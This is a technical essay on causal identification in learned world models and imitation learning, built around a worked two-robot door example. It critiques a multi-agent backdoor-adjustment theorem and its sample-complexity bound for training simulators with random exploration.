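One candidate is the intended action, z, which is what the agent would have done without random exploration. Once z is known, whether the agent's actual action matches it is pure chance, so the actual action reveals nothing more about the bear. The model learns how often each intended action comes up and what reward follows each pair of intended and actual actions. The backdoor adjustment formula, which is the one from the tutoring example, then gives

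P(reward | do(a)) = Σ P(reward | z, a) · P(z),

with the sum over intended actions. In the example, hugging yields 1 when the intended action was to hug and −0.5 when it was to run. Each intention comes up half the time, so the expected reward of an unconditional hug is 0.25, which is correct. The planner can also evaluate the policy "carry out the intended action", which is worth 0.5. Both are less than 0.6, so it stays at home. All this takes one extra binary variable instead of a picture of a bear. It does require every action to have some chance of following every intention, which is why the exploration has to be there.

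The repaired model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, the actions so far and z. Any other policy requires new recordings and retraining. For example, if the recorded agent ignored the bear, z contains no information about it, so the model can't represent a policy that looks for the bear before acting. A model that predicts every observation in full doesn't have this restriction, but it is slower.

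Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated exactly what each type of model would learn from recordings of each policy. With z, the value the planner predicted was always achievable in the real environment and never lower than the recorded policy's value. Without z, the planner's predictions became more unrealistic as the recorded policy got better. This is a problem for training simulators on expert demonstrations, because good demonstrators choose their actions based on what they see.

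Trained networks behaved similarly. With the home option available, a search over future actions kept choosing the forest when it used the model without z, but chose correctly when it used the model with z. In MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game, planning with the model without z earned visibly less reward. MuZero's search method coped surprisingly well with models without z, partly because its value estimate for the first action is correct, which makes the search less likely to explore a bad branch.

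The last test used images from a 3D T-maze, where an agent starts in a closed corridor and food appears at random on the left or the right. A trained agent turns towards the food, so in its recordings a turn in either direction tends to end at food. The experimenters started rollouts from frames that didn't show where the food was. The model without z produced food at the end too often. The model with z, which here was the policy's probability for each action, produced it about half the time, as it should. When the experimenters instead supplied z values from a real run in which the agent had seen the food, the rollouts consistently contained food, so z did carry the information that the policy had used.

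I would be cautious about how far this repair extends.

The repair needs access to the inside of the agent. Engineers who built the agent can log its intended actions, but a driving log has no record of what the human drivers intended. For such data, the main alternative is to record whatever the drivers could see. The repair also covers only changes of policy, and Rezende and colleagues left other changes to the environment for later work.

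### Imitators that rely on the wrong cue

Extra inputs can also cause problems. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied this in policies rather than simulators, using behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's action from the expert's observations. Suppose a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for pedestrians because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and drives well.

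In causal terms, the network has learned P(brake | light), but a robust driver needs P(brake | do(light)). The two differ because switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, these networks had lower prediction error but scored worse when they played.

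The paper also cites another group's driving results from a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But the same network drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This fits the explanation, although the comparison doesn't show which cue the network relied on.

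To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network on randomly chosen subsets of the inputs, so that it contained a policy for every subset. They then ran some of these policies in the environment and used the rewards to work out which inputs to keep. In the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of episodes. The alternative, asking the expert about selected situations, worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. Both methods require a form of intervention, so neither works from recordings alone.

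Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the original tests used simplified environments with the misleading cue added by hand. Its method concentrates on the most common such cue, the previous action, which lets it train without access to the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only by choosing the state in which an episode starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards an observation that the expert used, and they demonstrate it on two simple control systems.

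Simulators can also learn misleading cues. Ghosh gives the example of a driving model that wrongly learns that a car accelerates because the car next to it moves, when both cars are responding to a green light.

### Estimating the hidden causes

A model might be able to infer a hidden cause that nobody recorded. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, with physical quantities that a camera can't see, such as mass and friction. A ball's mass is a common cause of the present and future states because it affected the collisions that brought the ball to its present position and will also affect the next collision.

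Their model watches a scene in which several balls collide. For each ball, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns the observed path into a vector that estimates the hidden quantities. The model then receives an altered starting scene, with one ball moved or removed, and uses the same vectors to predict what would have happened. On scenes with two to six balls, it ranked the correct future first more often than a conventional world model did. It also solved more tasks within 50 attempts in a set of physics puzzles.

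The work has limited implications for recorded behaviour. The model was trained on 700 pairs of sequences, each with an original scene and the real outcome of the altered one, so it learned from examples of interventions, which ordinary recordings lack. Under the theorem, the effect of an intervention is identified if an estimator of the hidden cause converges to its true value, but that convergence is assumed, and it is the hardest part of the problem. Li and colleagues also treat the hidden quantities as constant over time. That is reasonable for a ball's mass but less so for a driver's plan, which can change during a recording.

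### The sequential backdoor criterion

The backdoor adjustment above dealt with one action. A sequence of actions is more complicated because earlier actions affect the circumstances in which the agent chooses later ones. For example, when a doctor gives a second dose after seeing how the patient responded to the first, that response is both a result of the first dose and a reason for the second.

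The sequential backdoor criterion specifies when recordings are enough to predict the result of setting the whole sequence of actions. For every action, the recordings must include facts, settled before that action, that account for any link between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effects. More exactly, let a1, …, aT be the actions and y the outcome. For each time t, some set of recorded variables z_t, possibly empty, must meet two conditions.

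1. Neither a_t nor any later action influences anything in z_t.
2. Delete from the causal graph all arrows that leave a_t and all arrows that enter later actions. In the graph that remains, a_t and y are independent given the earlier actions and z1, …, z_t.

Deleting the arrows that leave a_t removes its effects, so any dependence that remains must come from backdoor paths. The arrows into later actions can go because somebody is going to set those actions too, and their usual causes will no longer matter. If both conditions hold at every step, then

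P(y | do(a1, …, aT)) = Σ P(y | a1, …, aT, z1, …, zT) · Π P(z_t | a1, …, a_(t−1), z1, …, z_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over all values of the z's and the product over the time steps. Rezende and colleagues derive a formula of this form for their repaired model. The formula also needs coverage, as it does for a single action.

In FuzzyBear with the home option, the actions are going to the forest and hugging. The first needs no adjustment, so z1 is empty. For the second, z2 is the bear. Going to the forest can influence which bear the agent meets, because z2 only has to be unaffected by the hug and whatever follows it. z2 could not include scratches on the agent, because hugging can cause them, and comparing only unscratched agents would make hugging grizzlies look safe.

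The formula also has to take its weights from the days on which the agent went to the forest. The agent met a teddy bear on half of those days, which gives the correct value of 0.25 for going and then hugging. Using all recorded days could give the wrong weight. If the agent stayed at home on half of them, it met a teddy bear on only a quarter. If the log leaves out the bear and everything that passes on its influence, no choice of z2 satisfies the second condition.

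Let z_t be the state at time t, and suppose that a simulator predicts the full state and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The formula then reduces to multiplying one-step predictions together and summing over the intermediate states, which is what averaging over many rollouts does. An ordinary rollout is therefore already a causal adjustment, provided that the recorded state satisfies the criterion. A lone agent's unrecorded goal doesn't bias the result if it affects the world only through the agent's recorded actions, but it does if it reflects a fact that is missing from the state and also affects the outcome, as when the expert knows where the prize is.

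The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. The effect may still be identifiable from recordings that fail it, for example by using a recorded variable that carries the action's whole effect on the outcome.

Imitation needs a different version of the backdoor criterion, because an imitator aims to reproduce the expert's results rather than predict the effect of a fixed sequence of actions. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) provides one, the sequential π-backdoor, which also requires the chosen variables to precede each action. If it holds, an imitator that copies how often the expert took each action, given those variables, achieves the expert's distribution of outcomes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows by example that the conditions for imitation and for predicting interventions differ.

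*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the imitation criterion to a simulated walking robot in a maze. The criterion selects the robot's position, joint angles and velocities as inputs and excludes a misleading compass. The robot's orientation is unobserved, so perfect imitation is not guaranteed, but the robot still reached the goal in the medium-sized maze.

All these criteria assume that one agent acts at a time. According to Ghosh, agents that act simultaneously violate the standard sequential criterion, because a shared plan can link one agent's action to the next state through what another agent does at the same moment.

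## The identification argument for several agents

Ghosh's theorem concerns what we can learn from recordings of several agents about the effect of setting one agent's action. It builds on the two equations introduced earlier, s′ = f(s, a1, …, an, u) for the environment and ai = gi(s, zi) for each agent. Ghosh models rewards with an equation of the same form as the environment's. The argument does not cover changes in the noise u, such as a spell of bad weather. Below, z stands for the intents of all the agents together.

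### Why the history is not enough

With a single agent, intent reaches the next state only through that agent's actions. Conditioning on the history H, meaning the states up to now and the earlier actions, then blocks every backdoor path from the current action to the next state. A second agent adds a path that avoids the history:

a1 ← z → a2 → s′.

The example of the two robots at the door shows how much this path can matter. Suppose every attempt starts with the door closed and the shared plan is "go" half the time. Given the plan, the robots choose independently, and each pushes with probability 0.9 under "go" and 0.1 otherwise. The expected counts in 1,000 recorded attempts are as follows.

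| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Attempts | Door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushes | pushes | 410 | 369 |
| pushes | waits | 90 | 9 |
| waits | pushes | 90 | 9 |
| waits | waits | 410 | 41 |

Robot 2 pushes in half of all attempts, but in 410 of the 500 attempts in which Robot 1 pushes. A one-agent model therefore learns that the door opens with probability 378/500 = 0.756 when Robot 1 pushes. Conditioning on the history doesn't change this probability, because the closed door at the start gives no information about the plan.

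Ghosh's claim that the standard sequential criterion fails is based on this path. The claim is true of a version of the criterion that only allows adjustment for the past, but the original is more permissive. Pearl and Robins (2013; originally 1995) wrote it, in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, for plans made of "concurrent or sequential actions". It allows adjustment for any recorded variable that the actions being set do not influence. If only Robot 1's action is being set, Robot 2's simultaneous action qualifies. The multi-agent theorem therefore looks more like an application of the original criterion than an extension of it, but it is useful because it states which variable to adjust for.

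### The axioms and the theorem

Ghosh makes three assumptions.

1. Transition Markovianity: given the history and the actions of all agents, the next state is independent of the intents.
2. Decentralized policy: given the history and the intents, the agents' simultaneous actions are independent, and no agent's action influences another's within the same time step.
3. Confounding structure: the intents influence every agent's action.

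The theorem then states that

P(s′ | do(ai), H) = Σ P(s′ | ai, a−i, H) · P(a−i | H),

where the sum runs over the possible actions of all agents except i. The first factor is a joint-action model's prediction. The second is how often the others chose each set of actions after the same history. Ordinary conditioning on ai uses the same first factor but weights it by P(a−i | ai, H), which treats agent i's action as evidence about what the others are doing. Those weights are the only difference between the two calculations.

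For the door, conditioning gives Robot 2's push a weight of 0.82 and the theorem gives it 0.5. The adjusted prediction is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Both calculations give a 0.1 chance of an open door if Robot 1 waits. Pushing therefore appears to raise that chance by 0.656 in the recordings, while making Robot 1 push raises it by 0.40.

### The proof

The proof begins by splitting the effect of setting ai according to what the others do and which intents they have:

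P(s′ | do(ai), H) = Σ Σ P(s′ | do(ai), a−i, H, z) · P(a−i | do(ai), H, z) · P(z | do(ai), H).

The outer sum runs over a−i and the inner sum over z. This expansion uses only the law of total probability. Ghosh then simplifies each factor, which is easiest to follow from right to left.

Setting an action now can't change the plan z the agents already had, so P(z | do(ai), H) equals P(z | H). At the door, the probability of "go" stays at 0.5 when an engineer makes Robot 1 push, but it would rise to 0.9 if Robot 1 chose to push.

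Under the decentralized-policy axiom, the other agents don't react to agent i's action within the same time step, so P(a−i | do(ai), H, z) equals P(a−i | H, z). Robot 2 still pushes with probability 0.9 under "go" and 0.1 otherwise.

The remaining factor conditions on the history and every agent's action. The Markov axiom lets us drop z, and it no longer matters whether agent i chose its action or someone set it. The factor becomes P(s′ | ai, a−i, H).

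Because that factor doesn't contain z, the inner sum now covers only the others' behaviour:

Σ P(a−i | H, z) · P(z | H) = P(a−i | H).

Substituting this gives the theorem. The intents have disappeared from the formula, so nobody needs to have recorded them.

A calculation that does use the plan confirms the result. If Robot 1 is forced to push, the door opens with probability 0.82 when the plan is "go" and 0.18 otherwise. Averaging these using the plan's true probabilities, one half each, gives 0.50. Using the probabilities inferred from observing a push, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.756.

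The proof doesn't use the third axiom. If the robots had unrelated intents, the formula would still be correct, and conditioning on Robot 1's push would give the same number.

Ghosh also gives a graphical argument before the algebra, which is less secure. The standard test deletes the arrows out of the current action and into later actions, but Ghosh's definition deletes the arrows into earlier actions and out of later ones. This leaves the current action's effect in the graph, so the required independence would fail for any action that has an effect. The argument also starts from a path on which intent directly affects the next state, which the Markov axiom rules out. The theorem still holds despite both problems, because the algebra is enough to prove it.

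The graphical argument also assumes that the history is a "sufficient statistic" for the intents, which would ordinarily mean that it contains all the relevant information about them. The accompanying formula, however, only restates the Markov axiom. If the history revealed the plan, Robot 1's push would contain no further information about Robot 2, and conditioning would need no correction. Suppose that the plan lasts for several steps, both robots have just pushed, and the door is still closed. The probability of "go" is now about 0.99. For Robot 1's next push, the adjusted formula gives 0.812 and conditioning gives 0.819, so the gap has shrunk from 0.256 to 0.007. The adjustment matters most when plans are new or change often.

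### When the others react within a time step

No critique of the preprint seems to have been published yet. The objections below are therefore this report's own. They use the argument's equations and the door example, and other researchers have not yet tested them.

The decentralized-policy axiom is a substantial assumption. Suppose there is no plan. Robot 1 pushes at random half the time, and Robot 2 watches it and makes the same choice 82% of the time, quickly enough for both actions to fall into one time step. The expected counts in the log would be the same as in the table above. But making Robot 1 push would now also make Robot 2 push 82% of the time, so the correct answer would be 0.756, not the adjusted figure of 0.50.

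The log alone isn't enough to distinguish the copying robot from the shared plan. One also has to know how quickly the agents can react compared with the length of a time step. A driver can't respond to another car's brake lights within a hundredth of a second but may well do so within two seconds, so the same traffic can satisfy the axiom in a finely sampled log and violate it in a coarse one.

### The others' old habits are still in the formula

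The weights P(a−i | H) describe how the other agents behaved in the recordings. Suppose again that new software makes Robot 2 push only 10% of the time, whatever the plan. The table compares the predicted results of Robot 1's push with the actual results under the new software.

| Calculation | Weight on Robot 2's push | Probability that the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on an observed push | 0.82 | 0.756 |
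| The theorem's adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truth after the update | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The one-agent model is off by 0.576. Of this, 0.256 comes from treating Robot 1's push as evidence, which the theorem corrects. The other 0.32 comes from relying on Robot 2's old behaviour, which the theorem does not correct. If Robot 2 had instead changed to pushing 90% of the time, the door would open with probability 0.82, and the adjusted figure of 0.50 would be further off than the original 0.756.

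The joint-action table remains correct throughout, and the log is enough to recover it: 369/410 = 0.9 when both robots push and 0.1 in every other row. Ghosh presents the framework as a way to keep systems reliable when surrounding agents depart from their training behaviour. The first factor of the formula supports that hope, but the quantity that the theorem identifies does not. To predict the result of a deviation, one has to replace the weights with the others' new policy:

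Σ P(s′ | ai, a−i, H) · π_new(a−i | H).

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats replacing an agent's policy as a type of intervention. In the causal graph, this intervention removes the arrows into the agent's action and adds arrows from the variables the new policy uses. Replacing Robot 2's policy is a different intervention from do(a1), and working out its effect requires knowing, or at least predicting, the new policy.

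The notation do(ai) also does not specify whether the other agents know about the intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made after the agents have settled on their policies from interventions made before, to which self-interested agents can adapt. The theorem applies to the first kind, since it holds the other agents' policies at their recorded values. If an engineer announced that Robot 1 would push at every step, Robot 2's owner might retrain Robot 2 to push at every step too. The door would then open with probability 0.9 rather than 0.50.

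### Setting actions several times in a row

The theorem covers only one intervention, made after a history that the agents produced themselves. A planner usually has to evaluate whole sequences of actions, and applying the formula again at each step can reintroduce the error that it removed.

Suppose that the robots' plan is fixed at the start and that a planner makes Robot 1 push twice. At the first step Robot 2 waits and the door stays closed. Robot 1's push says nothing about the plan, because the planner chose it. Robot 2's wait lowers the probability of "go" to 0.1. At the second step Robot 2 will therefore push with probability

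0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

and the door will open with probability 0.244.

The formula instead uses Robot 2's behaviour in recordings with the same history, in which Robot 1 pushed and Robot 2 waited. In those recordings, Robot 1's push was evidence for "go" and exactly offset the evidence from Robot 2's wait. The formula therefore predicts that Robot 2 will push with probability 0.5 and that the door will open with probability 0.50, about twice the true figure. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, but here it distorts the prediction of another agent.

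In this example, if Robot 2 responds only to the plan and the door, one can fix the problem by leaving Robot 1's earlier actions out of the history and estimating how often Robot 2 pushes after having waited, which is 18% of the time. If Robot 2 also responds to those actions, leaving them out discards information needed for the estimate. The problem disappears if the agents draw a new intent at every step. Ghosh assumes something like this in another part of the paper, where intent coordinates actions "strictly at time t", but elsewhere describes unobserved intents as persistent confounders.

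### Confounding or missing data

Suppose that somebody sets every agent's action at once. The Markov axiom then gives

P(s′ | do(a1, …, an), H) = P(s′ | a1, …, an, H)

immediately, with nothing to adjust for. The shared plan affects which joint actions occur, but once the joint action is known, the plan has no other way to influence the door. This also holds for sequences of joint actions. A joint-action model with full observation therefore passes the ordinary sequential criterion without a multi-agent version of it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that the criterion is weaker than a requirement that no hidden variable influence the actions. A lasting plan violates that stricter requirement but satisfies the criterion, because somebody is going to set all the later actions that the plan would have influenced.

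Coverage can still be a problem. Pearl and Robins define identifiability for distributions in which every combination of the observed variables has positive probability. Without that condition, a formula may be correct in principle but impossible to evaluate.

Suppose the robots follow their plan perfectly, so the log contains 500 joint pushes and 500 joint waits. The door opens in 450 of the joint pushes and 50 of the joint waits. One explanation is the original table, in which the door needs both robots. Another is that only Robot 1's push matters. Both fit the log equally well. If somebody makes Robot 1 push while Robot 2 keeps to the plan, the door opens with probability 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.9 under the second. The theorem can't be used to decide between them, because applying it requires P(door opens | Robot 1 pushes, Robot 2 waits), and the log has no such case.

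This is a coverage problem, because recording the plan in the log would not solve it. Recording a confounder normally allows an analyst to adjust for it, but here it would only add a column reading "go" beside every joint push and "don't go" beside every joint wait. The log would still lack the missing case. In the original example, the robots sometimes depart from the plan, so the log contains all four joint actions and the plan does not need to be recorded. When every action and the full state are recorded, knowing the plan never affects whether the physical dynamics can be learned.

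Ghosh recognises the need for coverage. The paper distinguishes structural identifiability, which the theorem provides, from what it calls causal support, and notes that the adjustment cannot be evaluated on deterministic expert data. It recommends mixing random actions into the demonstrations, which supplies the missing joint actions. But it describes the difficulty with deterministic data as a persistent backdoor path, which is misleading for a simulator that receives the full state and every action.

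Intent is still worth considering because a shared plan is often why some joint actions are rare, and estimates for rare actions become poor well before those actions vanish from the log. If each robot follows the plan 90% of the time, 1,000 attempts include 90 in which Robot 1 pushes alone, and the estimate of the 0.1 in that row has a standard error of about 0.03. If each follows it 99% of the time, there are only about ten such attempts and the standard error is roughly 0.09. A neural network trained on such a log could get most of its predictions right while attributing the result to the wrong robot. Considering the plan helps an engineer guess which joint actions the log will rarely contain. The theorem also correctly shows that a simulator conditioned on one agent's action needs the others' actions as well.

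The formula includes the history, and exact histories hardly ever repeat, so the recordings can't be expected to cover every joint action after every history. This doesn't matter for the first factor, because in Ghosh's model the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, so the simulator can pool all recordings that share a current state. If intents last, the weights on the others' actions can't be estimated this way, because earlier actions then contain information about what the others will do next. The physical dynamics and the others' behaviour thus need different inputs and different amounts of data, which is a good reason to learn them separately.

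### Where confounding remains

A shared intent can still bias the joint-action term itself if the log is incomplete or the Markov axiom fails.

The simplest case is an unrecorded action. If the log leaves out Robot 2's pushes, neither factor in the theorem is available, and the analyst is left with 0.756. With more agents, the missing action can be harder to notice. Suppose a third robot follows the same plan out of the camera's view, and the door responds only to this robot's push. A model that receives the actions of Robots 1 and 2 would look to the analyst like a joint-action model. It would predict that the door usually opens when they both push, although their pushes do nothing.

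Hidden parts of the state have a similar effect. Suppose that the latch is free half the time and jammed otherwise, and that the robots can see which, but the log records only their actions and the position of the door. Each robot pushes with probability 0.9 if the latch is free and 0.1 if it is jammed. The door opens with probability 0.9 if both push and the latch is free, and 0.1 in every other case. When both robots push, the latch is almost certainly free, so a joint-action model learns that the door opens with probability 0.89. If an engineer makes both robots push regardless of the latch, the door opens with probability 0.50. This time the joint-action table is wrong, even though it includes every agent's action and all four joint actions occur in the log.

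The partial models that Rezende and colleagues studied fail for the same reason, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also notes. This limits how far the theorem applies under partial observability. Ghosh suggests that the sequential criterion can separate actions from intent in that setting too, but the history in the theorem consists of full states. Replacing them with partial observations requires a new argument that the observations contain everything that influenced both the actions and the next state. Past observations may be enough, for instance if they show that a jammed latch has already failed to move several times, but the axioms don't guarantee this.

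Intent can also affect the next state in ways the recorded actions don't capture. If the robots push harder under "go" and the log records only "push" or "wait", the same recorded joint action has different effects under different plans. Recording the force would restore the Markov axiom. Elsewhere Ghosh describes intent as a common cause of actions and transitions, but in the equations intent influences transitions only through the actions. If it also influenced them directly, z would not drop out of the proof and the theorem would not follow.

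Research on single agents shows that the problem is much harder in such cases. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies decision processes in which a hidden variable influences the action, the reward and the next state, and notes that researchers generally assume there is no such confounding. According to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), recordings of such processes don't identify the value of a new policy without additional assumptions or variables.

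*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes ordinary model learning as "fundamentally inconsistent" when a hidden context confounds the data, meaning that its estimates may not approach the right answer as the data grow. The paper's method recovers the expected rewards using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden context, if the proxies are informative enough. It combines these rewards with a transition model that averages over the recorded behaviour. That may suffice for evaluating one agent's policies in a stable setting. If the environment contains other agents, the simulator would presumably reproduce their old behaviour, since it is part of what the transition model averages over.

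## Random actions in the training data

An engineer can obtain the joint actions that are missing from a log by making the agents act at random some of the time. Robotics researchers have long added noise to demonstrations to train policies. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes DART, a 2017 method that perturbs an expert's actions during data collection. The noise takes the expert slightly off its usual path, so a robot that imitates the expert also has examples of how to recover. Ghosh instead uses random actions to train a simulator, and makes their frequency the central quantity in both the theory and the experiments.

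### The mixture policy

Before each action, a biased coin decides who chooses it. With probability 1 − σ the expert policy chooses, and with probability σ a random process does, for example by picking each available action equally often. Agent i's policy during data collection is therefore

P(ai | s) = (1 − σ) · π_exp(ai | s) + σ · ζ(ai),

where π_exp is the expert's policy and ζ the random choice. The number σ is the interventional strength. At σ = 0 the log contains only expert behaviour, and at σ = 1 the expert has no influence.

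The mixture is a soft intervention because it changes how an action is chosen without fixing its value. The intervention do(a) would remove every arrow into the action, whereas under the mixture the action still depends on the state and the agent's intent whenever the expert chooses it.

Suppose the two robots follow their plan perfectly except when they act at random, the plan is "go" half the time, and a random action is equally likely to be a push or a wait. Each robot then departs from the plan with probability σ/2. With σ = 0.2, the expected counts are 410 joint pushes and 90 solo pushes by each robot, exactly as in the log that illustrated the identification theorem. The table gives the expected results for other values of σ.

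| σ | Attempts out of 1,000 in which only Robot 1 pushes | One-agent model's prediction when Robot 1 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 188 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.50 |

If an engineer makes Robot 1 push, the door opens with probability 0.50 at every σ. The one-agent model overestimates this probability by 0.4 · (1 − σ)², so it is right only when every action is random. Ghosh acknowledges that a partial mixture doesn't completely cut the backdoor path, but a joint-action model needs only examples of every joint action, which any σ above zero will eventually provide.

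Logging the coin as well as the action would help the one-agent model too. The steps in which the coin gave Robot 1 a random action are a randomised experiment, because a push in those steps doesn't depend on the plan. The door opens after half of these pushes, which is the correct probability without any adjustment. At σ = 0.1, these steps make up a tenth of the log.

Random actions also take the agents into states that experts never reach. Ghosh illustrates this with noughts and crosses, which has 5,478 possible positions. Two players who follow the same sound strategy always draw, and many positions can't occur in their games. Ghosh simulated a million games with various proportions of random moves, and the games covered every position only when all the moves were random.

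The same randomness distorts the record of how agents normally behave. Suppose there is no plan and Robot 2 usually pushes 80% of the time. At σ = 0.5 it pushes 65% of the time, so a one-agent model learns that Robot 1's push opens the door with probability 0.62, compared with 0.74 in normal operation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a related problem in imitation learning, where injected noise can obscure the expert's intent and make useful extra coverage look like uncertainty about what the expert would do. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) designed a comparison of expert, noisy and grid-covering data for simulators, and predicted that noisy data would make a simulator more sensitive to actions than the other two kinds would, but slightly less accurate.

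One compromise is to collect a chosen share of trajectories without noise and add noise to the rest, as in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). An engineer could then learn the physical dynamics from all the trajectories and the agents' habits from the noise-free ones.

### The error bound

Ghosh proves a bound on the simulator's one-step error in terms of σ and the number of recorded transitions, N:

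largest one-step error ≤ J/√(Nσ) + ε_env.

The error is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions over all states and joint actions. J depends on the size of the environment, and ε_env is a floor that more data won't remove.

The proof has four steps. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of joint actions.

1. The random part of the policy gives every joint action a probability of at least σ/|A| in every state. The expert's part can only add to this.
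2. Let d_min be the share of time that the agents spend in the least visited state. The expected number of examples of any state and joint action is then at least N · d_min · σ/|A|.
3. With n examples of a state and joint action, the recorded frequencies of the next states are probably close to the true probabilities. A standard concentration inequality, applied to all states and joint actions at once, gives an error of at most √(log(2^|S| · |S| · |A| / δ) / 2n), except with probability δ.
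4. Putting the expected number of examples in place of n gives J/√(Nσ), with J = √(|A|/(2·d_min) · log(2^|S| · |S| · |A| / δ)). The distance between the neural network's predictions and the recorded frequencies is added as ε_env.

The simulation lemma then turns this into a bound on predicted returns.

Because of the square root, the benefit of randomness diminishes quickly. Raising σ, the share of random actions, from 0.01 to 0.1 divides the first term by 3.2, and so does raising it from 0.1 to 1. As σ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity and stops being informative, since the error is a total variation distance and can't exceed 1. Ghosh mistakenly infers that the error also goes to infinity.

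The bound is loose even for the door. Suppose the door has two states, open and closed, and is open in half of the recorded steps, so d_min is 0.5. With δ = 0.05, J is about 5.1. With 1,000 steps and σ = 0.1, the first term is 0.51, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 103,000 steps. At γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.05, the predicted return can still be off by 4.5 Rmax out of a possible 10 Rmax. I would use the bound to reason about how error changes with N and σ, not to decide how much data to collect.

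### Where the proof and the experiments differ

The first step of the proof assumes that a single coin flip determines whether all the agents act randomly or none do, and that when they do, the whole joint action is drawn at random. In the experiments, each agent has a separate coin flip. The table shows the difference for a pair of experts that would always push together, giving the probability of each joint action at σ = 0.1.

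| Joint action | One coin for both robots | Separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| Both push | 0.925 | 0.9025 |
| Only Robot 1 pushes | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
| Only Robot 2 pushes | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
| Both wait | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

If each robot has a separate coin, both wait at the same time only a tenth as often as the proof assumes, because both coins have to come up random at once. In general, the coverage floor for n agents is σⁿ/|A| instead of σ/|A|, and the first term of the bound becomes J/√(Nσⁿ). The door example would then need about a million steps instead of 103,000 for the same guarantee. The gap widens with more agents and smaller σ. Two-Door, one of Ghosh's test environments, has two agents with seven actions each and a training set of 84,000 transitions. In the best case, where all the data come from one state, the proof's assumption at σ = 0.01 guarantees at least 17 expected examples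 of each joint action, while separate coins guarantee only 0.17.

Separate coins are more useful for training a simulator if only one partner is likely to change, because they produce almost twice as many cases in which exactly one robot departs from the plan, though a shared coin is better for joint actions in which every robot deviates.

A smaller problem is that the proof treats every log as if it contained the expected number of examples. A joint action with probability 0.0025 appears 2.5 times on average in a log of 1,000 independent attempts, but about 8% of such logs contain no examples of it. When the expected number is large, a standard argument shows that the actual number is unlikely to be much lower, so repairing the proof would change the constants but not the dependence on σ.

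The bound also treats d_min as fixed, although how often the agents visit each state depends on how they act. In Ghosh's Giveway environment, two agents have to use a recess to pass each other in a narrow corridor. In the data with σ = 0.01, they never entered the recess or the part of the corridor in front of it. For those states, d_min is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Near-random agents may also rarely visit some states, since some can only be reached by acting sensibly for many steps. If d_min is low at both extremes of σ, the best σ lies in between.

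J contains the number of states and the number of joint actions, so the theorem applies only when both are finite, as they are in one of the three environments in the experiments.

### Tests with other policies

Ghosh's three coordination tasks are Two-Door, Navigation and Giveway. In Two-Door, two agents on a grid must open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, agents cross an open arena to reach their goals without colliding. Positions and forces are continuous in Navigation and Giveway, so only Two-Door satisfies the theorem's assumption.

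For each environment, Ghosh collected data at σ = 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99. The main datasets had about 30,000 transitions for Giveway, 84,000 for Two-Door and 300,000 for Navigation. The simulators were small neural networks of several designs, and most took an estimated causal graph as an extra input. All received every agent's action and returned a single predicted next state.

There were three test sets of 50 episodes each. The "biased-optimal" policy was the mixture with σ = 0.5, and the "random" policy was the mixture with σ = 0.9. The "adversarial" set mostly changes where an episode starts. In Navigation each agent begins on the other's goal, in Giveway both agents begin at the same end of the corridor, and in Two-Door the red door is already open. The set-up doesn't include an opponent trained to obstruct the other agents or exploit the simulator's errors.

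The main error measure is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the next state. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average next state. This standard is lenient for environments that change little between steps, because a model that predicted no change could score well below 1.

According to the main text, the adversarial error falls monotonically with σ in all three environments, by up to two orders of magnitude in Navigation. But according to one appendix, the error levels off or rises again from about σ = 0.75. In another, it falls by one to two orders of magnitude in Navigation and Giveway but shows no such trend in Two-Door. Ghosh did find a roughly tenfold fall with σ in Two-Door after making the training set 24 times as large, at about two million transitions. Two-Door is the only one of the three environments covered by the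 theorem, which suggests such a fall. The need for more data doesn't contradict the theorem, because some joint actions are rare with separate coins.

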